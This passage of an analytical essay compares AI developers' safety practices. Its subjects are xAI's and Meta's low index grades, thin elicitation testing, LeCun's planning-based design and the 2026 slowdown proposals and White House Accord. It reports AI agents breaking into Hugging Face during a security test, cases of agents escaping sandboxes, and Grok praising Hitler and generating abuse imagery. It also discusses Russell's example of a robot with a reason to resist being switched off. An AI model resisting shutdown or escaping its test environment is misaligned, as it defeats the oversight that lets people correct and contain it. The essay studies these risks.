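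They also criticized xAI for not trying hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities during testing, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task on its first attempt but succeed with better tools and a hundred attempts. A developer that stops after the first attempt saves time and gets a more reassuring result.

The leading developers set a low baseline because their own safety practices are weak. None had run a trial comparing how well people carry out dangerous tasks with and without its flagship model. OpenAI said outside testers finished their work only after many of its own employees had been using the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Leading and trailing developers have therefore both retreated from their promises, but thin testing is much more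 common among trailing developers.

### Incidents and their causes

xAI's worst recent incident concerned images. The reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate large amounts of child sexual abuse material and to create fake nude pictures of real people, including minors. In July 2025 Grok had also praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. The company blamed instructions that told the chatbot not to worry about offending people. Both incidents seem to have had more to do with the kind of product xAI wanted to offer than with a shortage of time for testing.

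Meta's chatbots have had sexual conversations with users, and a jury found against the company for $375 million in a case about children's safety. That case concerned Meta's social networks more than its language models, so it is stronger evidence about the company's general attitude to safety than about the AI race.

The leading developers have had serious incidents too. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they link to chatbots. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The break-in happened too late to affect the grades in the summer index.

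Counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies because it doesn't account for how many people use their products. If every chatbot caused one serious incident a year for each 100 million users, a company with a billion users would have ten a year, while one with 50 million would usually have none. Laboratories without products have no incidents at all, so their counts can't be used to predict how they would behave under pressure.

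### The case that a new approach would be safer

LeCun argues that his approach would be safer because designers could build limits into how a system chooses its actions. A language model generates text piece by piece, and a cleverly worded request can get around its training. LeCun's proposed system would instead use its world model to predict the results of many plans and choose the one with the lowest total penalty. Designers would include penalties for breaking rules, such as a very high one for moving a knife quickly near a person, and no wording of a request could remove them.

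The system would still depend on its predictions, and choosing the best of many plans tends to favor those it has predicted wrongly. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 plans, of which ten are dangerous, and its world model misses the danger in 1% of dangerous plans. If the robot picks at random from the plans that seem safe, the chance of picking a dangerous one is about one in 10,000. But if it picks the fastest plan that seems safe, and the dangerous plans are the fastest, it will choose a dangerous one whenever the model misses any of the ten, which happens about 10% of the time.

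The right costs are also hard to specify. In a 2019 online debate with LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, now one of the index's reviewers, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when off. LeCun answered that designers would add other goals and correct problems as they appeared. That approach may work for a kitchen robot, but it is much riskier for a system capable enough to resist correction.

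LeCun is also far less worried than his rivals about current systems. In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He blamed recent cases of AI agents going rogue on leaks in the sandboxes, or isolated environments, where developers test them (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026). Stronger isolation would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but METR found that about 700 agents had joined that attack, so the agents' behavior was also a problem.

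SSI's founders promised in 2024 to keep safety ahead of capabilities, and said that having no product cycle would protect the company from short-term commercial pressure. The race models support part of this argument, because a developer with no launch date has little to gain from skipping a few weeks of tests. But the pressure could return if investors lose patience or a rival gets close. Outsiders also can't check whether safety is ahead, and a developer that works in secret may make its rivals hurry.

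Keeping a system in the laboratory also means learning less about how it fails. Patel made this objection in his interview with Sutskever, pointing out that aircraft became safer largely because engineers learned from crashes. The Comet airliner is an example, since years of testing did not reveal its fatal weakness. Sutskever said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, although SSI's original plan was to build only a safe superintelligence. He also said he would like to build AI that cares about all sentient life, but did not explain how.

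Silver and Sutton were more open about the drawbacks of their approach. They acknowledged that agents acting on their own for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems trained less on human data might be harder to understand. But they thought such agents could adjust when people were unhappy with the results, and that the time needed for physical experiments would slow progress. An agent that learns mostly in simulations or from writing code would not be slowed in this way.

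### How trailing developers answered the call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed three steps (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to include authoritarian countries.

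xAI was the first major rival to respond. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, ahead of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk had also praised a proposal for AI oversight that Hassabis published in July, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A trailing developer gives up less than the leader by endorsing a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader slows down while the trailing firm continues at full speed. Musk was also trailing in March 2023, when he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had set up xAI that same month and had no such system, so the pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI got started. His support in 2026 may be sincere, but accepting outside evaluators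 and binding standards would be better evidence of that than backing a limit that applies only to the most capable models.

Zuckerberg was not among the chief executives whose replies Berkowitz listed. In July, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Zuckerberg had described wide access to powerful AI as itself a safeguard, because it would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the technology. On this view, spreading AI matters more than slowing its development.

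Some of his employees disagreed. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July employee statement, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI research if necessary (Fortune, 2026). On the day it appeared, 62 of the 1,134 signers worked at Meta, compared with 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Meta had the fourth-most signers of any employer, ahead of xAI.

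The developers betting on new approaches were also divided about risk. Sutskever signed the July statement (Willison, 2026), while LeCun called Amodei "deluded" in the October interview. Both expect something to replace current language models, but Sutskever supports preparing for a slowdown and LeCun doesn't see the danger. A founder's bet on a new paradigm therefore seems to be weak evidence of what they think about risk.

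It is unclear how much the call will change. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, Amodei said democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and Chinese critics called the idea a "Cold War tactic". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin wrote that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Anthropic and OpenAI, the leaders, have at least begun the first step by announcing arrangements for outside evaluators in the following two months.

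### What the White House Accord asks of them

Meta soon made a different proposal. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg suggested a voluntary agreement to President Trump at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it himself. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, signed the resulting Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on September 29. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

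The Accord's signers agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

As written, the Accord calls for the most change from the companies furthest behind on safety. The index's reviewers found that xAI had no audit or oversight body, and the institute recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. Both would have to create something described in the Accord that they lacked in June. Anthropic had already committed to outside audits.

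The effect depends on who does the checking. A board is a weak check on a chief executive who controls most of the shareholders' votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Unless someone else sets the standard, an external auditor can judge only whether a company follows its own rules. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

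The Accord therefore suits a trailing developer better than Amodei's proposal in one way. Amodei wanted limits on the rate of progress, which could also have applied to companies trying to catch up. The Accord calls for controls but does not require companies to slow down. An audit costs little for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, but a delay of a few months could be very expensive. Because the Accord's signers are large companies, it reveals nothing about what happens inside laboratories such as AMI Labs or SSI.

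### Other reasons for weak safety practice

Being behind is only one possible reason for Meta's and xAI's low grades. Size does not convincingly explain them, since Meta scored half as high as Anthropic despite having far more money and employees. A small laboratory might struggle to pay for a full set of tests, but neither company is short of money.

Age doesn't explain much either. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it was about two and a half years old. xAI was almost exactly that age when it published its own, very different framework in August 2025.

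Releasing a model's weights makes safety harder, because anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away. One of the index's indicators is whether developers protect their safeguards against such training, which probably lowers the grades of DeepSeek and other developers that routinely publish their weights. Meta has long favored open release and signed a letter supporting it in July 2026, but it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. xAI has mostly released the weights of older models. Open weights therefore can't explain much of either company's low score.

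At least at xAI, the owner's idea of safety seems to matter more. Former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that xAI's safety organization was dead and that Musk wanted the model to be "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. One also complained that the company was stuck trying to catch up. These accounts come from a few people who had left, but they are consistent with the Hitler incident and the reviewers' failure to find a safety team.

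Musk has also warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. Zuckerberg has been much less alarmed in public, yet Meta scored twice as high as xAI. An owner's stated fears are therefore a poor guide to what a company does. It may matter more whether the owner sees safety work as part of building a good product or as an obstacle to it.

Being behind can still make these tendencies worse. An owner who sees safety tests as censorship will find them easiest to cut when a rival is ahead, and a company that hires in a hurry may recruit engineers before testers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how a developer's testing time and safety staff change as its gap to the leader changes. Companies have these figures but rarely publish them. Auditors could collect them during the audits the Accord requires, if they were free to report what they found.
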